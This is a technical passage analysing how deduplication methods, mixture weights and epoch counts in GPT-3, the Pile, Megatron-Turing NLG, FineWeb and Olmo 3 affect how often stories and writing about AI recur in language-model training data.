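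Removal rates also vary by subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sorting web pages into domains and deduplicating each domain separately. Near-duplicate matching removed 36% of the tokens in mathematics, 42% in other science and technology, 52% in programming and 53% in general English. A technical explanation of how neural networks work is therefore probably less likely to be removed as a duplicate than a general news story about AI, although the categories are too broad to give a survival rate for either.

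### Scope

The same method can remove about half of a collection or about nine tenths of it, depending on which documents the developer compares. Penedo and colleagues tested this on FineWeb, starting with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls after basic filtering. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, a $d_s$ of 0.56. Deduplicating all the crawls together left 4 trillion, a $d_s$ of 0.11.

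They had expected global deduplication to improve the data, but a model trained on 350 billion tokens of the deduplicated text hardly beat one trained on text with no deduplication. To find out why, they looked at a single crawl from 2013. They had deduplicated the crawls from newest to oldest, so most of this one's pages matched something they had already kept. Deduplication had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and left about 31 billion. They deduplicated the removed text against itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this and another on the text that global deduplication had kept. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertising, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

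A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online and get crawled again, while much of what appears in only one crawl is junk. Removing every repeat then gives the junk a larger share of the pool. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mostly by shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that it can do harm when applied to clusters of fewer than about a hundred. After deduplicating each crawl separately, they also tried milder global methods, such as keeping one page per web address (5.6 trillion tokens left) or one copy of each line (4.4 trillion left). Every variant gave worse models, so they kept FineWeb deduplicated only within each crawl.

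Olmo 3's developers did deduplicate across crawls, but planned from the start to put repeats of the best pages back in later.

FineWeb's choice leaves repeats in the pool that an epoch count doesn't show. By the figures above, the average text in the 20-trillion-token version occurs about five times, so a model trained for one epoch sees it about five times. It could see a page that was in every crawl up to 96 times. An influential essay on AI risk that has been online since 2010 will probably have far more copies than a forum post that disappeared within a month.

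The opposite problem arises when developers don't check for duplicates across sources. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough memory to deduplicate the whole Pile, so they deduplicated only OpenWebText2 and the Common Crawl part, each against itself. An article about a chatbot could be in both if people shared the article on Reddit. Under the Pile's recipe, a model sees OpenWebText2 twice and the Common Crawl part once, so it would see that article three times.

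When developers check for duplicates across sources, their choice of which copy to keep also affects exposure. Because OpenAI removed WebText pages from Common Crawl, a widely shared AI story stayed in WebText and was sampled at WebText's weight. *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks its sources and drops the copy from the lower-ranked one. In either case, the surviving copy gets its source's epoch count, so keeping the copy from a different source can change the text's exposure without changing the number of copies in the pool.

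Splitting the work across machines can also narrow the scope of deduplication. Olmo 3's developers divided their web pages into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates within each part. If they assigned pages at random, an average of 8.7 out of 10 slightly different copies of an essay would have survived, while 10,000 near-copies of a page would have been cut to 32. Deduplicating within random parts therefore works well on spam and templates but removes few copies from small clusters.

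### Copies, reposts and retellings of AI stories

News agencies sell the same article to many outlets, so news about AI is probably the kind of AI narrative with the most copies. Whether the copies collapse into one depends on how much text each outlet adds. Suppose an agency story has 600 words and each site adds its own text around it, such as a headline, an introduction and links to other stories. With FineWeb's settings, the results would be:

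| Words added by each site | Similarity of two copies | Chance that two copies match | Share of copies that match no other, in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86 | 99% | almost none |
| 100 | 0.75 | 77% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 21% | 23% |
| 300 | 0.50 | 5% | 58% |

The last column assumes that no two sites add the same text. A copy can then match another only if, in at least one band, all eight of its smallest numbers come from the story. With 200 added words, the story makes up 75% of a page's sequences, so the chance that all eight come from the story in a given band is $0.75^8$, or about 10%. The chance that this happens in none of the 14 bands is 23%. If 200 sites ran the story, more than 40 copies would stay in the pool.

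Most copies are probably near the top of the table, because developers usually strip menus and footers from pages before deduplicating. For syndicated news and essays reposted in full, deduplication should mostly leave one copy per crawl, or one copy overall if the developer compares all the crawls. Excerpts mostly survive. For example, a blog post that consists of half an essay has a similarity of 0.5 to the original and a 5% chance of matching it.

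Deduplication removes almost no retellings. Two plot summaries of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, tell the same story in different words. Suppose each has 500 words and they share 50 of their five-word sequences. Their similarity is 0.05, and the chance of a match is about one in a billion. The film can have thousands of reviews, summaries, essays and forum discussions, and deduplication by wording will treat nearly all of them as distinct. Deduplication therefore probably lowers the share of AI news in the pool relative to writing about well-known AI films and novels.

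The way a developer lays out a forum thread can create duplicates. On Hacker News, a technology forum, comments branch into a tree of replies. Writing out every path from the first comment to the last reply would repeat the early comments many times. Gao and colleagues avoided this by following only one path down from each top-level comment, which left out many of the other replies. An argument about AI with 300 comments may therefore enter the pool with only a few dozen.

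A labelled sample, like the one for testing quality filters, could check these estimates. For each AI narrative in it, find the number of copies $c_i$ in the whole collection before deduplication. If the developer keeps one copy per cluster, the surviving fraction of tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i / c_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is again the length in tokens. It is essential to count copies in the whole collection and not just in the sample. Penedo and colleagues simulated a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document had 100 copies. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document looked unique. Even in a sample of 100 billion, most of the duplication was invisible.

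### Repeated passages inside documents

Removing duplicate documents leaves a lot of repeated text. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates across all the crawls in a version of FineWeb-Edu, which reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. They then split the remaining text into lines and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred once made up 54% of the text, lines that occurred two to four times made up 22%, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11%.

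The most frequent lines were mainly page templates, copyright notices and advertisements. Lines with only a few copies were more varied, and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, passages shared between versions of a document, and partial reposts. A line of film dialogue or a much-cited paragraph about AI could fall into either group, depending on how famous it is.

Wang and colleagues argue against keeping exactly one copy of everything. Their rule starts from a budget for a passage that occurs $C$ times:

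$$C \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

They borrowed this formula from a side effect of splitting a corpus into $N$ random parts. It gives the average number of copies of a passage that survive if a program deletes all the copies in any part that contains two or more. They set $N$ to about 33 and then kept fewer copies of longer passages, down to a single copy at 512 characters. A passage that occurs 33 times keeps about 12 copies if it is short and 7 if it has 256 characters. Any passage that occurs more than about 170 times is cut to one copy, whatever its length. Isolated short phrases are an exception, because the program deletes a stretch of text only if it has at least 100 characters.

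They trained a model on about 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and averaged its scores on eight tests. The original corpus scored 51.9, and removing near-duplicate documents lowered this to 51.5. When they also cut every repeated passage to one copy, the score was 52.1. Suffix arrays gave 52.8, and the new rule gave 52.9. The differences are small, especially between the last two, but they fit FineWeb's finding that removing as many repeats as possible does not work best.

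The choice of rule greatly affects well-known passages about AI. The Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction are about 320 characters long. That is below Olmo 3's 500-byte limit, so its substring step would normally leave them on every page that quotes them. The rule of Wang and colleagues would usually remove them from a page that quotes them in full, because so many other pages contain the same sentences.

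Catchphrases are shorter still and survive nearly all deduplication. Gao and colleagues counted all the 13-word sequences in Common Crawl and noted that repetitions of "the cake is a lie" had a high count. The line comes from *Portal*, a video game in which a hostile AI promises the player cake for completing a series of dangerous tests. The phrase has only five words, so a 13-word sequence has to contain it more than twice in a row. The count therefore measures how often people pasted the line repeatedly, and one page that repeats it a thousand times would add almost a thousand to the total. It is weak evidence of how many pages discuss the game or describe how its AI behaves. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether they counted before or after deduplication, but matching whole documents would not have removed repeats within one page.

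Developers sometimes want to keep such phrases. When OpenAI removed test questions from GPT-3's training text, it searched for shared 13-word sequences but ignored any that appeared in more than ten documents. Most of these were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that OpenAI wanted the model to learn.

### Semantic duplicates

All of these methods compare wording, but training on two differently worded texts can have much the same effect on a model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether models respond to such texts as if they were repeats. They made altered versions of 1,000 FineWeb-Edu documents by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping 5% of the words, replacing 5% of the characters, or capitalising every other letter. They then computed each text's gradient, the direction in which training on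 it would change the model's parameters. If a document and its altered version have similar gradients, training on the second largely repeats the effect of the first.

In weaker models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language and capital letters, and a document's gradient was often no closer to that of its own translation than to that of an unrelated English text. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its altered versions were clearly more similar than those of unrelated documents. Whether two documents count as duplicates therefore depends partly on the model.

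Larger collections also contain more texts with nearly the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues used a model to represent the meaning of about 190 million documents as lists of numbers, then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, this distance shrank steadily and predictably as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a collection of web text that a language model had rewritten, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. If developers add machine-written stories about AI to their training data, many of those stories will therefore probably be close to one another in meaning.

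The evidence that this harms training is less direct. The models that Kazdan and colleagues had the compute to train, with 34 to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They drew training text at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew with model size, partly because larger models train on more text and so repeat a small pool more often.

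Their theory gives a rough idea of what this could mean for a much-retold story. Let $\kappa$ be the similarity of the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for an exact repeat. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, $n$ versions of one story carry as much independent training signal as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \kappa (n - 1)}$$

unrelated texts. For 100 versions, that is 100 texts if $\kappa$ is 0, about 9 if it is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5.

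The right value of $\kappa$ for AI narrative is unknown. A translation keeps everything in the original, while a film review adds opinions, leaves out most of the plot and may discuss the actors more than the computer. Reviews of *2001* should therefore have a lower $\kappa$ than the translations in the experiment. Even when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is low, the extra versions can still affect the model. If their gradients point the same way, they add little new information but keep pushing the model in one direction, which could strengthen an association such as the one between computers and betrayal.

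## Reading the GPT-3 and Pile recipes

Two early recipes with published mixture tables, OpenAI's for GPT-3 and the one for the Pile, repeat Wikipedia about three or four times during training. GPT-3's training covered less than half of its larger book collection, and one pass over the Pile covers its main book collection one and a half times. Many people believe that language models are trained on books and Wikipedia many times over, probably because of these two recipes. That is roughly right about Wikipedia but mostly wrong about books.

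### GPT-3's mixture

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list five sources, with epochs for a training run of 300 billion tokens. The sources add up to a pool of 499 billion tokens, which gives each source's share of the pool:

| Source | Tokens | Share of the pool | Weight | Epochs, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410B | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
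| WebText2 | 19B | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12B | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55B | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3B | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 is a larger version of WebText, the collection of pages linked from Reddit. The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. They are fractions of training examples and also of tokens, since every example was 2,048 tokens long.

OpenAI did not need to repeat any text, since Common Crawl alone held more than the training run would use. It sampled the sources it considered better more often, and accepted what Brown and colleagues call "a small amount of overfitting" as a tradeoff. A model overfits when it learns the particular texts it has seen at the expense of learning language in general.

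Being read more than once doesn't by itself give a source a larger share. If $U$ is the size of the whole pool, dividing a source's weight by its share of the pool gives

$$\frac{w_s}{U_s / U} = \frac{r_s}{T / U}$$

where $T/U$ is the average number of epochs over the pool. For GPT-3 this average is 300/499, or 0.60. OpenAI therefore upsampled every source that GPT-3 read more than 0.60 times and downsampled the rest. The shares of WebText2 and Wikipedia grew about five or six times, and the share of Books1 about three times. Common Crawl and Books2 each lost a little over a quarter of theirs.

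OpenAI gave Books1 and Books2 the same weight, although Books2 is more than four times as large. It sampled without replacement, so GPT-3 trained on about nine tenths of Books1 twice and the rest once, but never trained on about 57% of Books2. Whether it trained on a particular novel about a robot depended mostly on which collection the novel was in. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check, because the GPT-3 paper describes both collections only as "internet-based" and lists no titles.

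Together, the two collections hold 67 billion tokens and supplied 48 billion training tokens, or 0.72 epochs. Their share rose only from 13% of the pool to 16% of the training text.

A Wikipedia plot summary was used in GPT-3's training about eight times as often as the average book in Books2, but a novel could still supply more text because it is much longer. At 1.3 tokens per word, a 100,000-word novel in Books2 supplied about 56,000 tokens on average, while a 700-word Wikipedia summary of it supplied about 3,100.

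### A row that doesn't add up

Anyone can check the epochs in the table with the formula $r_s = w_s T / U_s$. The formula gives 0.44 for Common Crawl, 2.0 for Books1, 0.44 for Books2 and 3.0 for Wikipedia. The table lists 1.9 for Books1 and 3.4 for Wikipedia, but rounding can explain both differences. A weight printed as 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a size printed as 3 billion could be off by a similar proportion.

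Rounding can't explain the 2.9 epochs printed for WebText2. A weight of 22% means 66 billion tokens of training, which is 3.5 times the dataset's 19 billion tokens. Even the smallest weight and largest size that would round to the printed figures give 3.3.

The weight is probably right, because if GPT-3 had trained on 19 billion tokens 2.9 times, the weight would have been about 18%, and the five weights would add up to only 97%. The mismatch more likely comes from the size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an earlier OpenAI paper (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), gives WebText2 22.9 billion tokens. Dividing GPT-3's 66 billion training tokens from WebText2 by 22.9 billion gives 2.9, so OpenAI probably calculated the epochs from this older count.

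The correct epoch count for WebText2 is still unclear. If the 19 billion figure is a mistake, GPT-3 was trained on it for 2.9 epochs. But OpenAI removed near-duplicates from each dataset, and 19 billion could be the number of tokens left from the original 22.9 billion. In that case, the printed epoch count is out of date and the true count is 3.5.

A sensible response to such a conflict is to check which results depend on it. Exposure to WebText2 is 66 billion tokens either way, since it doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so the conflict doesn't affect an estimate of how much AI narrative GPT-3 saw in WebText2. It does affect an estimate of how often GPT-3 saw one particular article, which should be given as a range of 2.9 to 3.5. Replacing the printed 2.9 with 3.5 without mentioning it would leave the next reader to sort out the discrepancy.

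### The Pile's mixture

The Pile has 22 sources. These are the ones most likely to matter for stories and discussion about AI, along with the main book collections:

| Source | Contents | Size (GiB) | Share of the pool | Weight | Epochs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Filtered Common Crawl | 227.1 | 27.5% | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| Books3 | Published fiction and non-fiction | 101.0 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 1.5 |
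| OpenWebText2 | Pages linked from Reddit | 62.8 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 13.0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| Gutenberg | Books from before 1919 | 10.9 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia | English articles | 6.4 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| BookCorpus2 | Books by unpublished authors | 6.3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| Hacker News | Comment threads | 3.9 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0 |

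The weights here are shares of total bytes, and a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes. The corpus itself includes repeats, which expand 825 GiB of distinct sources to 1,254 GiB of training text, so the average source appears 1.52 times.

Books3 gains nothing from its 1.5 epochs because of this average. It makes up 12.2% of the pool and 12.1% of the training text. Books as a whole, including Gutenberg and BookCorpus2, rise from 14.3% of the pool to 15.0% of the training text, an even smaller rise than in GPT-3. Gutenberg is the book collection that the Pile repeats most, but its books are older than the word "robot", so it must contain very little AI narrative apart from a few forerunners such as *Frankenstein*.

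Gao and colleagues chose the Pile's weights mainly by each source's type and size. They tried to raise the weight of academic texts the most, because they considered these the best data, and also raised the weight of small sources so that these would noticeably affect the model. They capped each source at three epochs per pass through the Pile and tried to stay at or below two. Only Wikipedia and Gutenberg went above two.

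These weights were judgements, not the results of experiments. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that the Pile followed GPT-3 in repeating some sources. They kept the Pile's weights for their own model, partly because they couldn't afford large tests of the alternatives and partly because smaller models had shown no noticeable effect. The Pile's weights are therefore poor evidence that training on Wikipedia three times is better than training on it twice.

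### More or less than one pass

The Pile's epoch counts apply to one full pass over the whole corpus, and few models stop after exactly one. To find how often a model read a source, multiply the printed epochs by the number of passes:

$$r_s = r_s^{\text{pass}} \times \frac{T}{T_{\text{pass}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{pass}}$ is the length of one pass in tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, a set of models built for research on training, counted 334 billion tokens. They trained each model on 300 billion, or 0.9 passes, so the models trained on the standard Pile read Wikipedia about 2.7 times. (Elsewhere the same paper puts the whole Pile at 300 billion tokens. That is the length of the training run, and only the larger figure fits the paper's warning that the models may not have seen all of the data.)

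GPT-NeoX-20B used the same tokenizer and was trained for longer. Black and colleagues trained it for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, for a total of 472 billion tokens, or 1.4 passes through the Pile. The Pile's limit of three epochs for Wikipedia applied to each pass, so the model saw Wikipedia about 4.2 times.

Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of every model on a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens. Dividing the original 334 billion tokens by the average of 1.52 copies gives about 220 billion, so most of the removed text was probably repeats that the Pile's developers had added on purpose. If so, deduplication largely cancelled the mixture weights. The models trained on this version made about one and a half passes through it, and would have seen a Wikipedia article as often as a web page.

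The two sets of models are useful to compare because they have the same architecture and the same number of training tokens, but Wikipedia appeared nearly twice as often in one set's training as in the other's. Every source's share changed at the same time, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

### From bytes to tokens

The Pile's weights are shares of bytes, but exposure is measured in tokens, and some kinds of text need more tokens per byte than others. Gao and colleagues measured this for each source with the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model. If $k_s$ is a source's number of tokens per byte, its share of the tokens is

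$$w_s^{\text{tokens}} = \frac{w_s^{\text{bytes}} k_s}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{bytes}} k_j}$$

The sum over all 22 sources is 0.292 tokens per byte. For Pile-CC, the calculation is 0.181 × 0.229 / 0.292, or 14.2%.

| Source | Share of bytes | Tokens per byte | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 18.1% | 0.229 | 14.2% |
| Books3 | 12.1% | 0.248 | 10.3% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10.0% | 0.243 | 8.4% |
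| arXiv papers | 9.0% | 0.353 | 10.9% |
| GitHub code | 7.6% | 0.441 | 11.5% |
| Gutenberg | 2.2% | 0.268 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | 0.237 | 1.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.2% | 0.814 | 3.4% |

GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on WebText, so it has single tokens for many common English words but breaks code and formulas into small pieces. When size is measured in tokens instead of bytes, code grows from well under half the size of Pile-CC to about four fifths of it, while the shares of web pages, modern books and Wikipedia shrink by between a seventh and a fifth.

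Most AI narrative is ordinary prose, so using the byte weights would overstate exposure to it. In a run of 300 billion GPT-2 tokens, those weights would give Pile-CC 54 billion tokens instead of 43 billion. Epochs don't need converting, because exposure and pool size are measured in the same unit.

The shares also change with the tokenizer. Black and colleagues trained a new tokenizer on the Pile and gave it single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in code. It encodes the GitHub text in over 20% fewer tokens than GPT-2's tokenizer does, so the token shares above are close but not exact for a model that uses it.

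### Sources with a weight of zero

Leaving a source out of a mixture is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but the mixture table has no row for it. Hundreds of GiB of fan fiction were available when the Pile's developers decided to leave it out. A single copy of 200 GiB would have made up about 14% of the Pile's bytes, making fan fiction the second-largest source, ahead of Books3 and every academic collection.

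The reason for excluding a source makes no difference to a model's exposure to it. Gao and colleagues left fan fiction out of the Pile for convenience, and the record of debates in the US Congress because it contained a large amount of racist material, but both have a weight of zero.

Developers can also exclude most of a source and keep the rest. For Pile-CC, Gao and colleagues divided the Common Crawl files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 of them, chosen at random. That is 0.6%. The formula for the pool then needs another factor, $c_s$, for the fraction of the source that the developer processed at all:

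$$U_s = R_s \times c_s \times f_s \times d_s$$

Using only some of the crawl's 3,679 chunks excluded far more of it than the Pile's filter did, since the filter kept about a quarter of its input. With the same settings, all the chunks would have produced about 38,000 GiB before deduplication between chunks, some 30 times the size of the finished Pile. The developers also sampled GitHub, but less heavily. They collected 631 GiB of code and kept a random 95 GiB to limit the size of the Pile.

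A random cut leaves $a_s$, the share of the source that is AI narrative, about the same, whereas leaving out fan fiction removes one kind of story almost completely. But a random cut does reduce the number of copies of each document. An essay about AI with 50 copies spread over the crawls would have an average of 0.3 copies in the 22 chunks. Most such essays would be missing from Pile-CC, and most of the rest would appear only once. This probably helps explain why the Pile's developers found so many fewer duplicates than Olmo 3's did.

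### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and NVIDIA reused 11 of the Pile's sources, half of the total, with very different weights to train a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also added two Common Crawl snapshots, RealNews (a collection of news) and CC-Stories (a set of story-like web pages).

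| Source | Tokens | Weight | Epochs | Epochs per pass in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 25.7B | 14.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| OpenWebText2 | 14.8B | 19.3% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 11.6B | 5.7% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 4.4B | 2.9% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Wikipedia | 4.2B | 4.8% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Gutenberg | 2.7B | 0.9% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| BookCorpus2 | 1.5B | 1.0% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| NIH ExPorter | 0.3B | 0.2% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
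| arXiv | 20.8B | 1.4% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| GitHub | 24.3B | 1.6% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pile-CC | 49.8B | 9.4% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | 68.7B | 13.0% | 0.5 | – |
| Common Crawl, early 2021 | 82.6B | 15.7% | 0.5 | – |
| RealNews | 21.9B | 9.0% | 1.1 | – |
| CC-Stories | 5.3B | 0.9% | 0.5 | – |

For Megatron-Turing NLG, Smith and colleagues picked the Pile sources they judged to be "of the highest relative quality", but the two teams judged quality differently. The Pile's developers favoured academic writing and included every arXiv paper twice, while Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only about a fifth of its arXiv collection. On average, an AI research paper in that collection therefore appeared about ten times as often in one pass over the Pile as in Megatron-Turing NLG's training.

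Books3 is given 1.5 epochs in both recipes, but the effect on its share of the training data differs. In this pool, the average is 0.80 epochs (270/339), so 1.5 epochs nearly doubles Books3's share, from 7.6% to 14.3%. In the Pile, the average is 1.5 epochs, so Books3's share barely changes.

The 11 Pile sources that Smith and colleagues left out include Hacker News, OpenSubtitles and PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers. These three contain much of the Pile's forum argument about AI, film dialogue with fictional computers and academic discussion of machine minds. Some of this text must also exist on ordinary web pages, so exposure to it didn't fall to zero. RealNews added about 24 billion tokens of news.

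Unlike GPT-3's table, this one is consistent in every row, allowing for rounding, once we reduce each pool by the 2% that Smith and colleagues set aside to measure the model's progress. Without that reduction, a few rows are slightly off. For OpenWebText2, 19.3% of 270 billion is 52.1 billion tokens, and dividing by the full pool of 14.8 billion gives 3.5 epochs instead of the printed 3.6.

Comparing Smith and colleagues' token counts with the Pile's sizes reveals a larger problem with Wikipedia. The Pile's 6.4 GiB should come to about 1.6 billion GPT-2 tokens, yet Smith and colleagues list 4.2 billion for what they describe as the same source. Their counts for the other ten sources are all lower than the Pile's sizes imply, as expected after more deduplication. OpenAI's count for Wikipedia was 3 billion. If a single copy has 3 or 4 billion tokens, either the Pile contains more Wikipedia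 text than its table lists, or it repeats Wikipedia fewer than three times. The Pile's figure of three epochs for Wikipedia is therefore less certain than it looks, and so are the figures of 2.7 and 4.2 calculated from it.

With that caution, the number of readings in the four training runs was:

| Kind of source | GPT-3 | Pythia, standard Pile | GPT-NeoX-20B | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
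| Filtered web crawl | 0.44 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 2.9–3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Largest book collection | 0.43 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Wikipedia was heavily repeated but supplied only about 9 billion of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens and 13 billion of Megatron-Turing NLG's 270 billion. Pages linked from Reddit were repeated about as often and supplied 66 billion and 52 billion, or about a fifth of each model's training. Articles and essays about AI that Reddit users had upvoted were therefore among the most heavily repeated AI text for these two models, and they belonged to a much larger category than Wikipedia.

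## How current recipes set weights and repeat documents

GPT-3's recipe favoured Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and the smaller of its two book collections. Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 along with their training data, is a good example of a more recent approach to setting weights. Of those three GPT-3 sources, only Wikipedia is still a separate source in Olmo 3's recipe, and it supplies 0.04% of the main training text.

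### The Dolma 3 Mix

*Olmo 3* calls the main training text Dolma 3 Mix. It lists the size of each source's pool and the number of tokens the developers drew from it, which together give the epochs:

| Source | Pool | Share of the pool | Training tokens | Weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8,140B | 87.4% | 4,510B | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972B | 10.4% | 805B | 13.6% | 0.83 |
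| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137B | 1.5% | 409B | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1B | 0.37% | 152B | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4B | 0.23% | 50.8B | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69B | 0.04% | 2.51B | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The average over the whole pool is 0.64 epochs, so any source above that makes up a larger share of the training text than of the pool. The share of mathematical web pages grew the most, sevenfold. Code's share grew almost fivefold and that of arXiv papers almost fourfold, while the share of ordinary web pages fell by about an eighth.

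GPT-3 was trained on all of Wikipedia about three times, and Olmo 3 was trained on about two thirds of it once. Wikipedia supplied about 9 billion of GPT-3's training tokens but only 2.5 billion of Olmo 3's, though Olmo 3's training run was 20 times as long. Wikipedia's share fell partly because Wikipedia has grown more slowly than training runs have. Olmo 3's developers would have had to repeat it 48 times to give it 3% of their 5.93 trillion tokens, the share it had in GPT-3's training, and they avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. But even four repeats would have allowed a weight of 0.25%, six times the actual one.

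This table has no row for books, which made up 16% of GPT-3's training text. (Wikibooks is a small collection of free textbooks and manuals.) A novel about a robot could reach Olmo 3 only if it was on a web page or in one of the PDFs. By contrast, Olmo 3 saw each paper in the arXiv collection, including those about AI, 2.4 times on average, or about 3.2 times if the same paper was also among the academic PDFs and no step removed the overlap.

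Olmo 3's sources also end at different dates. The web pages and PDFs run to December 2024, but the arXiv papers stop in April 2023 and the Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Olmo 3 therefore learned about more recent chatbots almost entirely from the web pages and PDFs.

The larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, so its epochs are about 7% lower than those in the table. *Olmo 3* describes its document counts for the mix as counts of unique documents, but it lists 526 million code files from a pool of 167 million, so some of the counts must include repeats. It also lists 3.15 billion web pages from a pool of 9.67 billion, so although 0.55 epochs sounds like more than half, the model was trained on at most a third of the distinct pages, and fewer if that count includes repeats.

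### Choosing weights with small models

The Pile's developers set their weights by judgement. Olmo 3's developers used experiments, with a method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe in detail:

1. Train many small models on random mixtures. Each has 30 million parameters and reads 3 billion tokens, and the mixtures scatter around the sources' natural shares of the pool.
2. Test every small model on a fixed set of tasks.
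3. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the weights.
4. Find the weights with the best predicted average score, leaving out any mixture that would repeat a source too often.

The score is in bits per byte. It measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer to a question, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower is better. The formula for task $i$ is

$$\hat{f}_i = c_i + \exp\left(\sum_s A_{is} w_s\right)$$

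where $c_i$ is a floor that no mixture can get below, and $A_{is}$ is negative if text from source $s$ helps with the task. The limit on repetition is

$$w_s \le \frac{k \, U_s}{T}$$

where $k$ is the largest number of epochs allowed. With $k = 4$, the 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages could have filled at most 2.3% of Olmo 3's training text, and with $k = 7$ at most 4.0%. They got 2.6%, so the limit may well have held them back.

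The method needs this limit because training the small models can't show the harm from repetition. Each one trained on only 3 billion tokens, fewer than even the Wikipedia pool contains, so none could have run out of any of the six sources. Without a limit, the formula would treat the fortieth reading of a useful page as worth as much as the first.

Chen and colleagues checked whether results from such small models carry over to larger ones. They trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, and the two rankings of the mixtures had a correlation of about 0.90. The correlation was only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million parameters. In a later test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture reached a given score in a third of the steps it needed with natural proportions, so the method works for the scores it targets.

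Olmo 3's developers set the weights in rounds, each time freezing the proportions they had already found and adjusting only the rest. They first balanced the main sources and the topics within the web pages, then the programming languages, and finally the topics within the PDFs, which were ready last. Because their own web collection was unfinished, they worked out the web topics on DCLM's filtered web pages and expected the preferences to carry over. The final weights therefore work well on certain tests, but the developers found them in a convenient order, and somewhat different weights might have done as well.

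### What the tests reward

Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. A topic gains weight if training on text about it helps a small model predict the answers to those tasks. No group of tasks covers storytelling or opinion, so fiction and commentary gain weight only if they help with mathematics, code or commonsense questions.

The optimised mixture greatly raised the weights of "Science, Math, and Technology" and "Software Development" among the web topics. *Olmo 3* reports that this improved the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.056 bits per byte, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The developers attribute slightly weaker results on tests of general knowledge to this emphasis on science and technology.

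Other tasks would have produced other weights. The developers ran the method again with only question answering, only mathematics or only code as the target:

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
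| Tuned for all of them | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

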